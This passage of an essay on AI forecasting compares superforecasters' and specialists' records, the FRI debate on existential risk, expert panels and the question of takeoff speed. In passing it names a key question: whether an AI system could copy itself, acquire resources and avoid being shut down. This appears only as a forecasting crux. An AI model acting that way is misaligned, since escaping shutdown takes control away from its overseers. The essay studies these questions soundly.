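Progress was faster than both groups expected. An AI won gold at the olympiad in 2025, but the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median specialist in 2030.

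The specialists did better on all four questions. By the rule that Christiano had proposed for his bet, each result should shift an outsider's trust according to the ratio of the two probabilities. Multiplying the four ratios gives

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who had trusted the groups equally would now trust the specialists 65 times as much about AI. That factor is far too high because the four questions are not independent, and one mistaken belief about the general pace of AI would distort all four answers. If the four results count as one observation of average strength, the factor is just under three.

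Across all 38 questions, FRI found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Both were too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as cheap hydrogen made with renewable power, so general skepticism about new technology doesn't explain their mistakes about AI. FRI also found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The groups' records therefore provided very little evidence about which was right on the question that divided them.

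### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023, FRI tested whether the participants had failed to agree because they hadn't properly considered the other side's reasons. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree to find out what evidence would change their minds. FRI recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read and argued for eight weeks, typically spending about 80 hours each. FRI reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024.

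At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic said 0.1%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%. FRI found little sign that the remaining gap came from misunderstanding or lack of effort.

An outsider who wants to give both groups equal weight still has to choose how to average them. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Forecasters often prefer a geometric average, because it treats a fall from 1% to 0.1% as seriously as a fall from 10% to 1%, and this gives

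√(0.20 × 0.0012) ≈ 1.5%

The choice of formula changes the answer almost sevenfold, which is far more than the argument changed either camp's opinion.

FRI then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The best it found for the years up to 2030 was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants said how each answer would change their estimates. If they judged their own reactions correctly, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

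The camps were much closer when they considered a longer period and a broader set of very bad outcomes. The sceptics put the chance of such an outcome in the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, giving people time to notice a danger and respond. The worried group thought that a more intelligent kind of machine could change the world quickly, and didn't think this claim needed extraordinary proof.

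This is very close to the division Treder described in 2007. It also plausibly explains why so little evidence changed anyone's mind, since a sceptic sees a new AI system as one more product, while someone who expects sudden change sees the same system as an early warning. But FRI chose the 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the study shows little about how common either view is or whether less committed people would be easier to persuade.

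### A panel that keeps forecasting

In its next project, FRI asks questions more often so that some of the forecasts can be checked sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) compares the views of computer scientists, economists and technologists with those of the general public. FRI also asks superforecasters the same questions. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Yet the median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

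FRI also described three futures for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prizewinning novels, outperforms any software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant without transformative effects. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of the panel, says the average expert gave the rapid future a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, leaving about half for something in between.

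A reader complained that FRI had misreported this result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. FRI had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each future was closest to what had happened. An expected share of 23% equals a 23% chance if everyone will agree by then, but an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate might also expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The complaint seems right, and it matters here because the survey question is close to the question of whether a break will have occurred.

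*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by FRI in June 2026, reported that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, but their date was now slightly earlier.

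In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from 2026, FRI said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its own panel was substantially underestimating progress. An earlier FRI study of biological risks had found the same problem. Most of its experts thought AI would not match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so in 2025.

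Benjamin Todd (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic, expecting within six months things that took six to eighteen. Todd included his own forecasts from March 2025, which also underestimated progress.

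This seems to favour the company leaders, but 18 months is a short test. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate in a period of fast progress, whether or not they understand its causes. Peter Voss, whose ten-year forecast failed in 2017, also ran an AI company. To be useful, a forecaster's record would have to include a slowdown that they correctly predicted.

### Is the dispute about philosophy?

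Fisher and Severini divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They argue that the underlying disagreement is about whether intelligence can be non-biological, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology will develop exponentially, steadily or not at all. In their view, no answer to these questions can be proved scientifically, which would help explain why so much forecasting has settled so little.

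A dispute between Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis illustrates their point well. Modis says that the trends Kurzweil calls exponential are S-curves that will level off, and Kurzweil replies that they merely disagree about when. Early data can't settle this. If *f* is the fraction of its ceiling that an S-curve has reached, then

S-curve ÷ matching exponential = 1 − *f*

When the S-curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is only 1% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect in most historical records. At half the ceiling it is 50% below, a gap that is easy to see.

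But a philosophical disagreement can later become a factual one. Modis fitted an S-curve to data from the early 2000s and suggested that the share of people using the internet would level off at around 72%. The share in the United States is now about 92%. Fisher and Severini note that he did not present the figure as a rigorous forecast, but it was specific enough for later data to show that it was wrong.

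The tournament also counts against the strongest version of their claim. Superforecasters and specialists disagreed about what machines would soon be able to do, giving different probabilities for the same test scores, and the results favoured the specialists. Fisher and Severini themselves cite evidence about the course of technological development, one of the questions they consider beyond proof. The economists they cite estimate that research productivity is halving about every 13 years, so society must double its research effort in that time to keep progress steady.

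Their account fits the adversarial collaboration much better. The participants had the same facts but still disagreed about how fast the world normally changes. Records of past technologies and economic growth are evidence about this, but people have to decide which records are relevant. A century of American growth makes a break look very unlikely, but Hanson's record of two million years contains two breaks. The experts' forecasts don't help settle which period is the right comparison.

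Some sceptics also avoid long-range forecasts, which may be wise but means a tournament can't score them against forecasters who make them. Fisher and Severini describe the philosopher Margaret Boden as doubting the value of long-range prediction altogether, and the economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

### Being wrong about dates

The resolved forecasts were about when AI would reach a certain level. A technology can reach a level early without any jump, so these forecasts do not show that the people who expected a sudden break were right. For example, a forecaster who extended the old trend of Epoch's index, 6 points a year, would have expected a gain of 42 points to take seven years. At the new rate of 14 points a year it takes three, so the forecast would be off by four years even though progress at the new rate is smooth.

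The olympiad is a real example of this, because the gold medal came years before the tournament's participants expected it but only a year after the silver. A technology can also arrive late but suddenly. For instance, Phoenix was wrong about when the nanofactory would arrive, but that is no evidence against his estimate that getting from the first fabricator to a factory would take 40 days.

The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed evidently treat when machines will be able to do every task and how suddenly change will follow as separate questions. Between 2016 and 2023, the date they forecast for such machines moved 14 years earlier, while their median estimate of the chance of a tenfold speed-up within two years of such machines arriving stayed at 20%.

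The errors weaken the argument that outsiders should expect gradual change because most experts do. Experts who misjudged three years of progress in AI deserve less deference about what will happen once AI does most of the research. However, they misjudged the progress of machines, and it would be wrong to assume the same error in their forecasts of jobs and output. Kokotajlo's record shows how different the two kinds of forecast can be.

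A better test would ask forecasters about intervals instead of dates. For instance, they could predict how long an AI company will take to go from automating half of its research with AI to automating nearly all of it, and how much faster its models will be improving a year later. People who expect a sudden takeoff should predict a shorter interval and a larger increase than people who expect a gradual one, even if both groups agree on the starting date. AI Impacts' question about the two years after human-level AI has this form, but nobody can score the answers until such machines exist. Forecasts about research automation should be possible to score earlier, provided the companies publish the figures.
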